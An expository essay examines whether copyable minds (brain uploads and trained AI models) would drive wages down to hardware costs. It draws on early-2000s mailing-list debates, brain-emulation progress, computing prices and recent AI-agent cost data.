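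An upload would have the advantage of keeping its memories when copied. Hanson's contract lawyer would store hers in the connections of her simulated brain, so a copy would remember the client she met that morning. But her operators would have to save the momentary activity of the whole brain along with its wiring, and because the connections would keep changing, the two lawyers would remember different things by evening. A company that improves a trained model can send one new file to every machine. Replacing a thousand lawyers who had each spent a year with different clients with copies of just one of them would erase what the other 999 had learned.

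### Would everything else have changed too?

Brown had explained his other claim more fully the day before. He expected basic nanotechnology between 2010 and 2030, brain simulation between 2030 and 2050, and AI, neural interfaces and enhanced intelligence sometime in the same decades. He thought whichever came first would influence the rest, so a plausible scenario had to state an order and a timetable. He pointed out in a second message that cheap computers able to run an upload would also be available for AI research.

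Brown had asked forecasters to state their assumptions about what comes first. Hanson replied that by this standard nobody could discuss anything, which was too quick, since forecasters can state their assumptions and still make forecasts. Hanson had stated his own in the title of his essay, *If Uploads Come First*, but he hadn't worked out how the other technologies would affect his conclusion.

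Many of the changes Brown predicted would barely affect the argument that wages would fall. If software became as abundant as Brown expected, virtual houses, films and legal textbooks would cost nothing. The uploaded lawyer in the last section's example wanted $10,000 a year on top of the $30,000 it cost to run her brain. With so much available free, she might settle for $2,000, and wages would fall further than before, though her life might be no worse. She would still need a computer, which nobody can copy like a text file. Mind editing would make it harder to predict what workers would be like, as Brown warned, but it gives no reason to expect higher wages.

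AI is the exception, because Hanson had assumed that nobody could write software to do the lawyer's job. He told Brown that sentient AI was a vastly harder problem than uploads and seemed "very unlikely" to come first. When Brown asked why, Hanson cited the "definite impressions" left by nine years of AI research. Brown's caution on this point has held up much better, since AI systems now do a good deal of skilled mental work and nobody has uploaded even a mouse.

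Brown's stronger claim, that easy copying would come only when virtually everything important was software, has turned out wrong, at least for trained models. People can copy a model overnight, while houses, power stations and chip factories still take years to build. He was more accurate about mental modification. Anyone who downloads K3.1 Pro may retrain it, and developers routinely change how a model behaves before deploying it.

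### Brain emulation in 2026

A trained model starts out as a file. The computers that train it store every number, so it can be copied as soon as it exists. A brain has to be measured first, and whatever the instruments miss will be missing from every copy. Hal Finney raised this problem in a July 2000 message, writing that the shapes and positions of neurons would be useless without knowing how neurons operate and change over time. Hanson, who answered the message, was optimistic that people would know enough in thirty to fifty years, or between 2030 and 2050.

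Researchers now have excellent maps of one small animal, the fruit fly. In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, made by the research institute HHMI Janelia, Google and other partners. *果蝇版黑客帝国来了*, by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan, 2026), reports that the map of 166,700 neurons took ten years to make and required 44 person-years of checking by hand. Within two days of its release, a graduate student, Evan Smith, had used it with help from an AI model to fly a simulated fly around the video game Minecraft.

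The first copy took ten years and the next took two days, but this is weaker support for Hanson's point than it seems. Smith copied a map of a fly's brain, and it is doubtful how much of the fly that map captures. Mineault examined the demonstrations that followed and found that most of those whose code he could trace didn't connect the fly's senses to its movements through the mapped brain. The person who made one, in which a fly plays a rhythm game, said it was overtrained on a single track and didn't work on others. Other projects put a flexible trained program on top of the map, and that program may produce most of the behavior. The map gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not the exact strength or delay of each connection, or the electrical properties of the cells.

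A more careful attempt had appeared in March, when the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body. The simulated fly walks and grooms itself, but it can't form a memory. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) explains that nothing in the model lets experience change the connections. An upload with that defect could not learn a client's name. The fly model also doesn't meet the standard Zanichelli and colleagues set for even a minimal emulation, which requires, among other things, that connections can change, grow and disappear as a brain's do.

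A full map of the human brain is much further off. The largest piece imaged in enough detail to see single connections is about a cubic millimetre, and the first release of that data included only 104 fully checked neurons. Expert reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours on each. At that rate, checking all 86 billion neurons in a brain would take about 150 million working years, so the job depends on better automation.

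Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the nematode in the 1980s to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) uses a budget of $100 billion for a human map, or about $1.16 per neuron. Hanson's first upload, at under a billion dollars, would require a price of about a cent per neuron, and that would cover only the map. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away".

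If someone does produce an upload, copying it should still be easier than making the first one. A scan fine enough to show every connection would fill at least 2 zettabytes, or 2 billion terabytes, but only the people making the first upload would need it. The finished model would be far smaller. The neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, has roughly 164 trillion connections. Recording where each one leads and how strong it is would take about 1,000 terabytes, if each connection needs 6 bytes. That is 200 times Bradbury's guess, and a real emulation might need much more. Sending 1,000 terabytes would take nine days over a 10-gigabit line and about five and a half years over the business line of 2000.

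The second machine, needed to run the copy, would be the larger obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simulation by Lu and colleagues that had as many neurons as a human brain but fewer connections, and was wired according to coarse brain scans. It used about 14,000 GPUs and ran at least 65 times slower than a living brain.

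## What would each copy cost to run?

Robert Bradbury objected that copies would not be cheap, because each would need a room-sized machine. On 13 July 2000, he forecast that such a machine might take 10 to 15 years to become cheaper to run than a person is to feed, assuming nobody yet had advanced nanotechnology. He added that an upload that didn't own its computer might have to pay IBM a hefty lease.

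*Corporate Uploads Take Over* (Hanson, 2000) quotes a more specific message that Bradbury sent later that day. He had in mind a supercomputer like Blue Gene, a $100 million project that IBM had announced the previous December. IBM wanted it to reach a petaflop, or $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations a second, and early estimates were that it would take up 2,000 square feet. Bradbury thought a copy would run slowly even on 100 petaflops until researchers learned which details of the brain they could leave out. Until then each copy would need a data centre, with air conditioning and security as well as power, so he didn't expect thousands of copies to appear suddenly.

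His estimate of 10 to 15 years was reasonable for the time, and perhaps a little optimistic. If one petaflop is enough after all, the machine costs $100 million and lasts five years, and electricity is free, then a copy costs $20 million a year. If the price of computing halves every 16 months, the time it takes for a copy to become competitive depends on the price it has to undercut.

| The copy must cost less than | Price must fall by a factor of | Years needed |
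|---|---|---|
| An employee at $50,000 a year | 400 | 11.5 |
| Groceries at $3,000 a year | 6,700 | 17 |
| $500 a year | 40,000 | 20 |

Bradbury's food test therefore adds more than five years to the wait, although an employer would care only about the first row. The wait in that row is still over a decade, which is a long time for investors.

### Hanson's replies

Hanson answered the next morning with what he called the "Corporate Uploads Take Over Premise". The premise was that running an upload would become cheaper than paying current wages while human labour was still valuable, and well before most people could afford to upload themselves without destroying their brains. He asked critics to dispute the premise or his inferences from it, or else accept the conclusion. The premise gives no date, so it is consistent with Bradbury's figure of 10 to 15 years.

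Bradbury then argued that uploads would have to compete with people who had better computers to help them, and that the cost of those people's labour might fall too. Hanson replied that nearly all the hardware that makes people more productive would do the same for uploads. He later added that wages had been rising for centuries and computer costs had been falling rapidly for decades. He couldn't see how wages would fall faster than computer costs unless uploads or AI were already widespread.

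Bradbury also suggested that environmentalists might persuade customers to prefer services from "real" people. Hanson thought this would matter only at the margins when an employer could hire a human for $50,000 a year or an upload for $500. He didn't derive the $500, and his wage argument holds without it, since an upload at $40,000 would also undercut the human. But his answer about customers depends on a large gap, because plenty of people pay 25% extra for a product they approve of, while very few pay a hundred times as much.

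Bradbury also expected nanotechnology to make human labour cheap by making living cheap. Hanson said he had no idea why cheap living would lead to cheap labour. Employers pay for what a worker produces, and cheap food doesn't change that unless it brings in more workers. Copies are different because someone can always make another when the wage is above the running cost. The next day Bradbury himself asked whether competition between copies shouldn't push the cost of labour down to roughly "the amortized cost of the hardware plus the energy required to operate it". Hanson agreed that it would, once enough competitors had entered the market.

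By 15 July, they agreed that running costs would eventually set the wage, but still disagreed about how soon those costs would be low. That depended on how much computing a mind needs, and neither had a figure that the other accepted. Hal Finney had also raised this issue, citing calculations by Billy Brown that a detailed neural simulation would need more computing power than anyone could have without nanotechnology. Hanson expected to save "many orders of magnitude" by discarding irrelevant detail once scientists knew which details mattered.

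### The $40 million mind of 2002

Two years later, on 27 March 2002, SL4 member Dani Eder posted *Hardware Progress* (Eder 2002), which gave an updated price for building a human-level mind out of ordinary PCs. About an hour later, Eugen Leitl forwarded it to the Beowulf list, whose members built supercomputers from ordinary PCs. The forwarded copy has Leitl's name at the top, so readers can easily mistake him for the author.

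Eder started with the price of a single PC, which was $710 for the case, motherboard, 1.3 GHz processor, memory, disks and networking. He estimated that the processor could do 1.375 operations per clock cycle, or about 1.79 billion a second, so the PC cost $397 per gigaflop (a billion operations a second). His optimistic estimate of what human-level AI would need was 100 teraflops, or $10^{14}$ operations a second. That is 100,000 gigaflops, so the computers to run one human-level AI would cost $39.7 million.

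He then calculated that an employer should be willing to pay $3 million for the hardware. A technical professional cost $120,000 a year in total, a computer could put in five times as many productive hours, and he allowed five years for the hardware to pay for itself. He called the $3 million figure the "economic crossover". He thought performance per dollar would have to double about 3.5 times to reach it, and that this would happen within four years.

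The arithmetic is nearly right. His formula divides $722 by the processor's speed, but his parts add up to $710, which is the figure that gives his answer of $397. Going from $39.7 million to $3 million takes a factor of 13.2, or 3.7 doublings. The extra fifth of a doubling would delay the crossover by about three months, at 16 months per doubling.

Eder's omission of electricity costs matters more, and Bradbury was right to insist on including them. Eder's mind needs about 56,000 PCs. If each drew 100 watts and power cost 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, the bill would be about $2.5 million a year, four times the $600,000 in salaries that the machine would save. Even at the crossover, if electricity use had fallen as fast as prices, electricity would cost nearly a third of the savings.

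A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 1,750 of them, so a machine that never stops works five times as long. An upload would have less of this advantage because it is a model of a person and would presumably want to sleep, and somebody would still have to pay for its hardware while it slept.

### What the cluster builders thought

Eder counted on a new generation of AMD chips to cut costs twenty-fold by 2006. In the same *Hardware Progress* thread, Christoph Wasshuber (2002) of Texas Instruments wrote that smaller chip features don't cut costs that much, partly because the tools to make them cost more. He expected a two- to five-fold reduction at most, which would have left Eder's digital mind well short of the crossover.

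Robert G. Brown (2002), a Duke University physicist, not the Extropians' Billy Brown, was more hopeful about hardware in *Hardware Progress*. In a second message, he estimated that performance doubled about every 16 months, and he expected processors to get 8 to 32 times faster in four years at the same price. Eder's factor of 13 falls within that range.

Robert Brown objected that Eder had used the processor's theoretical peak speed, when slow memory could cut real performance to a quarter of that or less. He also argued that if intelligence needs many processors to work closely together, the network between them would matter more than their speed, and networks were improving more slowly than processors. He called the calculation "moderately naive", but allowed that Eder had probably meant it as fun.

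His main objection was about software. He wrote that nobody knew how intelligence works, and that perhaps existing computers could be intelligent if someone knew how to program them. Until computers could think up work for themselves, he preferred to see them as amplifiers of human ability. One person with a computer might replace many people at some tasks, but he could not foresee computers doing without that person.

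Later prices suggest that Eder was roughly right about the trend but started it from too low a price. Calvin University's *Microwulf* page describes a small cluster, built in 2007, that cost $2,470 and reached a measured 26.25 gigaflops, or $94 per gigaflop. Eder's crossover needed $30, so the price was still about three times too high at the date he predicted. But the Calvin figure is for measured performance. If Robert Brown's factor of four is about right, Eder's PCs cost about $1,600 per measured gigaflop in 2002, and the price had fallen 17-fold in five years.

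The crossover arrived soon afterwards. An undated essay from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, puts graphics processors at about $2,500 per trillion operations a second. At that price Eder's mind would have cost $250,000, a twelfth of what he thought an employer should pay. In AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, Katja Grace (2015) used a brain estimate by Hans Moravec and found that the necessary hardware had become cheaper than a $100-an-hour human in about 2009. If the estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software, she wrote, "we would already be in the robot revolution". On this estimate, employers could have bought the computers for at least a decade after 2009, but they had no human-level software to run on them. Hanson's 1994 essay had started from a similar gap between hardware and software, but he expected uploads to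 fill it.

### How much computing does a brain need?

Moravec (1995), in *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, started from a part of the brain that engineers could already imitate. He compared the retina's circuits for detecting edges and motion with computer vision programs that do the same job, and estimated that matching the retina would take a billion computations a second. He estimated that the whole brain would need ten thousand times as much, or $10^{13}$ computations a second. In the same essay, he gave his human-scale robots of 2030 to 2040 three times that computing power. His later paper, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that cheap machines would have the required power in the 2020s.

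The retina may be a poor sample. The Foresight Institute essay notes that it is probably highly optimised, doesn't learn, and contains less wiring than the rest of the brain. Its author still took the scaled-up figure as a reasonable upper bound and was comfortable dividing it by ten.

Other methods give very different answers. Hanson (1992), in *Lillipution Uploads*, compared three estimates, which convert to $10^{13}$ instructions per second for Moravec, $10^{12}$ to $10^{16}$ for Ralph Merkle, and $10^{18}$ for a writer named Schwartz. The futurist Ray Kurzweil later chose $10^{16}$. AI Impacts compared the rates at which brains and computers move information, and got between $10^{16}$ and $3.4 \times 10^{17}$. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, described $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ as conservative.

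In the 1994 essay, Hanson used round figures of $10^{15}$ instructions a second and $10^{15}$ bits of fast memory. He combined these with Eric Drexler's designs for mechanical computers built atom by atom to estimate how small an upload's body could be if its brain still had to fit inside its head. He arrived at a height of about 7 millimetres. A body that small moves about 260 times faster than ours, so its brain must also run 260 times faster, and it gives off 16 watts. He thought such uploads would "glow like Tinkerbell" in air and might prefer to live underwater.

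The other estimates Hanson listed give very different sizes and power use. Moravec's figures imply an upload 3 millimetres tall that gives off about a third of a watt, while Schwartz's imply one 3 centimetres tall that gives off roughly 3,500 watts, more than a large electric heater. An upload that uses 16 watts at 260 times human speed would use about 0.06 watts at ordinary speed, and its electricity would cost a few cents a year. But Hanson gave no price for the brain itself, which nobody can build.

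Chips that people can buy allow a better comparison. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, the data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle cost about $35 billion, draws about 1.1 gigawatts and has the computing power of 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about $50,000 and 1.6 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. An H100 does about $10^{15}$ operations a second at the low precision AI models use, the same as Hanson's figure for a brain. If the $50,000 is spread over five years and electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, each H100 equivalent costs about $11,000 a year.

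| Operations per second | Yearly cost | Below a $50,000 salary? | Below $3,000 of groceries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | $110 | Yes | Yes |
| $10^{14}$ | $1,100 | Yes | Yes |
| $10^{15}$ | $11,000 | Yes | No |
| $10^{16}$ | $110,000 | No | No |
| $10^{18}$ | $11 million | No | No |

Hanson is right for any estimate up to about $4 \times 10^{15}$, or about five times that for a mind that works around the clock. At the top of the range, Bradbury is still right a quarter of a century later. The table also supports Hanson's remark about wages and computer prices. Eder paid $397 per gigaflop, and at New Carlisle's prices a gigaflop costs about 5 cents, so the price has fallen about 8,000-fold while wages have risen. Part of that fall comes from less precise arithmetic.

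Eder had noticed the uncertainty himself, and by January 2003 he was telling SL4 that a brain might need anything from 100 to 100,000 teraflops. He kept his $3 million crossover, allowed seven years for people to put the computers to use, and dated the singularity to between 2015 and 2030. Michael LaTorra thought the reasoning was sensible but the guesses were too uncertain to narrow down a date. Eder's most demanding case required computing at $30 per teraflop, and computing at New Carlisle costs about $50 per teraflop.

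Memory is a bigger problem than speed, much as Robert Brown warned. One H100 could do the arithmetic for Hanson's upload, but holding it would take about 1,560, because Hanson's $10^{15}$ bits are 125 terabytes and each chip holds 80 gigabytes. At New Carlisle's prices, those chips would cost $78 million to buy and about $17 million a year to keep, close to the $20 million a year above for a copy on Blue Gene. Slower memory would cost much less, though Hanson specified fast memory. For similar reasons, Epoch AI recently stopped judging chips by raw speed alone. Jason Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* adds memory and communication between chips to the comparison.

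The brain-sized simulation by Lu and colleagues is also evidence for Bradbury's view. It used 14,000 GPUs and ran at least 65 times slower than real time. If its speed rose in proportion to the number of chips, running it in real time would take about 900,000 of them. At $11,000 a year each, that would cost $10 billion a year for one mind that can't do any work, so Hanson's savings of "many orders of magnitude" have not yet arrived.

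### What AI agents cost

Trained AI models have avoided most of this expense, partly because copies can share hardware. Running a model doesn't change its weights, so a server can hold one set in memory and use it to handle many requests at once. Each additional active copy needs only a share of the server and some memory for its own working data. Uploads couldn't share hardware this way, because their connections would change as they learned.

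The price of a fixed level of ability has also fallen quickly. Epoch AI estimates that for language models it has dropped by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. At the slowest rate, a task that costs $100 today would cost about $11 next year and $1.23 the year after. Elliot Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that no other transformative technology has become cheaper so quickly for the same performance. Better algorithms account for only part of the fall. To isolate that part, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, looked only at models with public weights, where competition keeps margins thin, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware.

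This strongly favours Hanson where a job stays the same. If a model can review a standard lease today, the same review will soon cost almost nothing. But customers keep moving to newer models and giving them harder work. In *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*, Michael Watkins (2026) compares this to the pricing of cars by model year, because old abilities become cheap while the latest stay expensive.

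In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether the latest models were getting more expensive than the people they might replace. He noted that in seven years models had grown 4,000-fold in size and the amount of text they generated per task had grown about 100,000-fold. He used a chart from METR, an organisation that measures AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, that it completes half the time. Ord calculated an hourly rate for each agent by dividing the money spent on a task by the hours a person would need to do it.

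METR's human engineers cost about $120 an hour. At their most economical, the AI agents ranged from 40 cents an hour for xAI's Grok 4 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Their rates rose steeply as they approached the limit of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, while o3 cost $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks, the length at which it failed half the time. Hiring a person for an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as for a one-hour task, whereas each model reaches a point where spending more barely helps.

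Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and warned that METR had estimated the OpenAI prices from those of an older, expensive model. His method probably also exaggerates the cost, because it takes a spending limit high enough for the most expensive tasks the model completes and divides it by the length of a typical one. METR's records of individual runs, priced at public rates, give much lower figures. GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours cost a median of about $1.29. Across successive models, tasks near the limit of their ability have cost roughly 3% of what a person would charge, with no upward trend.

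Even if four attempts in five failed, the agent that costs 3% of the human price per attempt would cost only 15% of it per success, provided it was cheap to check which attempt had worked. This supports Hanson's view for tasks the models can do. Bradbury may be right about tasks at the limit of their ability, but newer models can do much harder tasks than those in Ord's chart.

### GitHub's bill for 800,000 lines

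Benchmark tasks are short and self-contained, so a large commercial project makes a useful check. In 2026 GitHub moved the program that runs its Copilot coding agent from the programming language TypeScript to Rust. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Stephen Toub (2026) describes the result as 800,000 lines of production code and says that GitHub couldn't have afforded the rewrite before agents. In a passage that Mark Downie (2026) quotes in *Making the migration affordable*, Toub estimates that it would have taken a whole team a year or two. Instead, one developer did most of it in a few months while the rest of the team kept adding features.

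In a sceptical review, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Milan Jovanović (2026) notes that headlines credited the move of Copilot's runtime to Rust to one engineer and $120,000 worth of AI use. The work took about 14.5 weeks, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), so the AI cost about $8,300 a week. At that rate, a year would cost about $430,000, more than most engineers earn.

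The comparison with a team is much more favourable to AI. If a team of five engineers, each costing $200,000 a year, had needed 18 months, it would have cost $1.5 million. The AI bill plus 14.5 weeks of one such engineer comes to about $176,000, less than an eighth as much. GitHub paid about $9 for AI for each hour the team would have worked, well within the range of Ord's most economical rates. The true saving is smaller, because people reviewed the AI-written code in 128 batches and the single developer relied on tests that others had helped to write.

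That is strong evidence for Hanson's view on price. It also fits Robert Brown's description of computers as amplifiers, since one person with agents did the work of a team, but GitHub still needed that person.

### How many copies can the chips run?

Hanson expected uploads to multiply as fast as factories could build brains for them. Chip factories now set a similar limit for AI. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Capacity for running agents has grown faster because newer chips suit the work better. Jason Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) that this capacity rose 4.6-fold while raw computing power rose 2.6-fold.

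At 4.6-fold growth a year, a million agents could become a billion in about four and a half years without using a larger share of the world's chips. At 2.6-fold, it would take a little over seven years. Both rates are far too slow for Hanson's critics to call the copies instant. Even so, the number of agents would grow much too quickly for wages to adjust as they did when populations grew by births.

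Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Some of that pays for training and research, and a large total doesn't mean that each copy is expensive, because when the price of an hour's work falls, customers often buy so many more hours that they spend more overall. The same page reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about once a month, and those researchers are well placed to judge whether the agents are worth the money.

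Bradbury's room full of machines is a fair description of where AI runs, except that the machines now fill a campus with its own substation and many copies share them. Stewart reports an estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist, but this is an upper bound that assumes they run on cheap models. If customers insist on the most expensive models, the same chips will support far fewer agents.

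## Would a million copies do the work of a million people?

Someone who could afford to run a million digital minds would still have to get useful work out of them. In September 1996 Peter McCluskey asked the Extropians list what would keep AI salaries above zero if the supply of AIs was nearly unlimited. He also asked how hard it would be, with a million copies of himself, to create his own Exxon. Exxon had about 80,000 employees at the time, so a million copies would have been about twelve times its workforce.

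Lyle Burkhead (1996) argued in *SCI and ECON Nanotech* that starting a business with copies would be as hard as starting one already was. The founder would still have to conceive the project, write a business plan, raise capital, hire the copies, specify their jobs, train them and organise them. Burkhead called the two situations "isomorphic", meaning they had the same structure.

He was right that every task on his list would remain, but copying would make some of them much cheaper. It wouldn't reduce the capital needed, because oil fields and refineries aren't software. Hiring would cost almost nothing, and the founder could train one copy for each kind of job and then duplicate it. Specifying the jobs and organising the workers would still be expensive, and these tasks make up a large part of the fitting cost.

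Burkhead also argued that copies would want to be paid, as he would if he were one. Humanity already copies itself every generation, he wrote, and the millions of new workers don't work for free. Two hours later, Dan Clemmensen replied in *Re: SCI and ECON Nanotech* (1996) that a million copies of him would compete with each other, so whatever pay he demanded, one of them would accept less. Pay would drop to what an AI needs to sustain itself, as in Hanson's 1994 essay.

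Clemmensen partly agreed with Burkhead about Exxon, though. If he had the hardware to run a million copies of himself, he would rather run one self a million times more capable, "if possible". Programmers know that splitting a job between processors is hard, and that beyond a certain number, each extra processor can slow the job down. He said the same was true of adding staff to a project.

Some arithmetic shows why. Ten people who all need to talk to each other form 45 pairs, while a million form about 500 billion, so a large organisation needs managers to limit who talks to whom. Some work also has to happen in order. If a fraction $s$ of a project is sequential and $n$ copies share the rest perfectly, the project speeds up by a factor of

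$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/n}$$

If the sequential share of the work, $s$, is 5%, a million copies finish at most 20 times as fast as one. A single mind that thought a million times faster would speed up the sequential part too. But to build that mind, an engineer would probably have to spread one train of thought over a million machines, the problem Clemmensen had just described as hard.

### Calibration and Geniebusters

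In his Exxon argument, Burkhead used a method he called calibration. He judged an imagined technology by finding something real with the same abilities and asking what it was like to deal with.

Six days earlier, Burkhead had imagined having a pipeline built from his back yard to the Saudi oil fields. In the story, he gives the heads of Exxon, IBM, Genentech and the engineering firm Bechtel a specification and tells them to finish by the end of the following year, and they do. Nobody would believe this, so he retold the story with companies whose employees are the size of mites, and asked why a mite-sized Exxon would take orders from him when the real one wouldn't. He concluded that any system able to build such a pipeline would contain many human-level intelligences, which would want to be paid.

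Burkhead later expanded the argument into a website called Geniebusters, a critique of *Engines of Creation*, the 1986 book in which Eric Drexler popularised the idea of machines that build things atom by atom. Burkhead defined a "Genie" as an entity with at least human intelligence that works for free, and said there would never be one. In a passage that Burkhead (1999) reposted in *Re: Geniebusters*, he argued that robots are either automatons, which somebody has to program, or agents, which somebody has to pay, so building a skyscraper would have a labour cost either way.

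Billy Brown (1999), in a post headed *Geniebusters*, agreed that inventing nanotechnology wouldn't end economics. But he thought calibration worked only if the two systems had similar properties, and he rejected two of Burkhead's comparisons. He argued that a general-purpose nanofactory differs from an industrial nation in too many ways to use one to predict the other. He also pointed out that AI researchers had often written non-sentient programs for tasks that people once thought required sentience.

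Burkhead replied that his claim covered only software that replaces people who make unsupervised decisions requiring human judgment. He wrote that many other employees were automatons for all practical purposes, and that machines would go on replacing them. Brown eventually called the method "a very useful tool for pruning back wild speculations", but only one of several that a forecaster needs.

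Yudkowsky was harsher. He called the idea that an AI would refuse to work for free "a tad anthropomorphic". People object to unpaid work because evolution selected against those who didn't, and a designed mind need not have that history. In an earlier post, he had said that the parts of Geniebusters that weren't wrong were tautological. If cost means atoms plus intelligent labour, the cost of a dinner never falls, but people could still eat beef Wellington every night without working.

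McCluskey replied in April 1999 that ten years earlier he would not have believed that search engines or his favourite operating system could be free. He argued that if someone released an AI as open source, copying it would cost almost nothing, and supply and demand would push the price of intelligence down to the price of the hardware. He was much less sure about when anyone would have an AI to release.

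Burkhead's critics have been right about pay so far. AI agents now make plenty of decisions that require judgment, and their users pay for computing and the developer's margin but not a salary. But the critics said much less about organisation. Darin Sunley, in a message dated 1998 but archived with the posts of April 1999, wrote that he could duplicate software workers like any other program and run as many as he wanted. But if he ran a million, he would still have to find work for each of them.

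Geniebusters never attracted much interest. In *Drexler Debunked?*, a comment on the Foresight Institute's site, Mark Gubrud found some of Burkhead's points interesting but complained that he "never calculates a number". Gubrud also reported that other pages of Burkhead's site contained Holocaust denial and white-supremacist material.

### Fifteen thousand accountants

In July 2000, Robert Bradbury raised a related objection in *Re: Corporate Uploads Take Over*, asking what good 15,000 copies of one accountant would do him (Bradbury, 2000). He wanted workers who learned new skills faster than humans, and he expected copying to create bottlenecks. For example, he suggested that a company that made 3,000 copies of a scriptwriter would then need 3,000 directors. He pictured corporations trading 4,000 physicians and 3,000 scriptwriters for 400 nanoengineers.

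Hanson replied that a copy only has to be as good as a well-paid human to earn as much. Learning faster might be better, but it wasn't necessary. He said rapid change would make wages more uneven and adaptability more valuable, but he didn't see how that affected his argument.

Hanson was right about the accountants, who don't have to work together because each can keep the books of a different business. The United States has more than a million accountants, so 15,000 more would barely change the market. Bradbury's point about directors is stronger, since a script is worth little without the rest of the film crew, but a company that can copy scriptwriters can also copy directors. The bottleneck would last only if a necessary worker had never been uploaded, or if the missing input was a studio or a cinema.

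Hanson conceded in 1994 that copies might lack originality and would have to learn most jobs from co-workers, which is closer to Burkhead's concern. In the same essay, he suggested that people who work well together might be copied as a group, to create "team families". This would help, because a copied team would already know who is good at what and who doesn't get along, but it would still have to learn about its new customers.

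### What an employer saves by copying

Copying saves mainly on training. Suppose it costs $500,000 to educate a refinery engineer, and another $30,000 in salary while she learns her way around one refinery. A thousand engineers for a thousand refineries would cost $530 million. An owner who could copy an engineer would pay the $500,000 once and the $30,000 a thousand times, for a total of $30.5 million. Nearly all of that total is fitting cost, the $30,000 spent while each copy learns its own refinery.

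In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson said the wage for a job would fall to the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two good workers to compete. This formula counts only the training that copies can share. It omits what a worker has to learn about one particular workplace, such as a refinery. That omission is reasonable for a billion lawyers who do standard work, but not for workers who run a refinery for Exxon.

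Copies can also be temporary. A copy that works for eight hours and then ends needs a third of the hardware time of one that also rests for sixteen hours. Hanson told io9 that this saving was so large that most em workers would be temporary. An employer could start each day with fresh copies of a rested lawyer who already knows the client, but they wouldn't know anything the previous day's copies had learned.

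In 1998, Joe Jenkins proposed a way around this. He imagined coming back from holiday to 1,000 hours of work, making 100 copies of himself to do ten hours each, and reading the "lessons learned" notes they left before they ended. Hanson (1998) pointed out in *Re: Uploading: End of the mundane* that after 26 rounds, a new copy would face 2,600 sets of notes and would not have done any work for a year. If each set took five minutes to read, the copy would need about 217 hours to read them all before starting a ten-hour job.

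Developers now use AI agents much as Jenkins wanted to use himself. They start many copies from the same weights, give each copy a piece of the work, save its notes and shut it down. Hanson's objection applies here too. An agent can hold only so many notes in its working memory, so somebody or something has to decide which ones to keep.

Copying also lets an employer choose the best worker available. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked in *The Duplicator* (2021) what would happen if people had the machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that instantly copies whoever steps into it. He argued that much of the economy is an effort to make the most of a few overbooked people. Copies of Google's chief executive could work at every level of the company and make decisions as the original would. Copies of the biochemist Jennifer Doudna could try the experiments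 she has no time for, or move into physics and computer science.

The example of the chief executive answers Burkhead well. Large companies spend a great deal on meetings and reports meant to tell people what the boss wants. Managers who were recent copies of the boss would already know most of it. They would know less of it as their experiences diverged from his, and they would know no more than he does about a pump in Texas.

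Karnofsky's larger claim is that copying people would make economic growth accelerate. In his example, 100 people produce 100 units, every 10 units pay for one more copy, and new ideas raise productivity by 5%. A year later, 110 people produce 1.05 units each, so output is up 15.5%. The larger population then has more ideas, and growth speeds up. He acknowledges that ideas may get harder to find. The copies must also have different ideas for this feedback loop to work, but a hundred new copies of Doudna would presumably all start with the same idea.

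Later debaters had the same argument about John von Neumann, a mathematician who also made major contributions to physics, economics and computing. A sceptic objected that a group of identical von Neumanns wouldn't be very useful until they specialised, and that retraining them would take time and money. An enthusiast answered that a von Neumann who wanted to build a chemical factory could make a dozen copies of himself. One would spend a few months learning chemical engineering, another accounting, another industrial automation, and then they would plan the factory together. Sellers would probably offer a version that already knew accounting. On this view, a mind is valuable because it can work out things it doesn't yet know.

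The two ended up fairly close. The sceptic expected a significant delay before such minds transformed society, and the enthusiast accepted a delay of perhaps a few years. Burkhead's word "isomorphic" is too strong, because a company that needs six months to train its first chemical engineer, and can then have a thousand more at once, is in a different position from one that has to wait for a thousand students to graduate. The enthusiast also suspected that one mind that had studied all the subjects in turn would do better than the team, which is close to what Clemmensen had wanted in 1996.

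### What happens when AI agents work in teams

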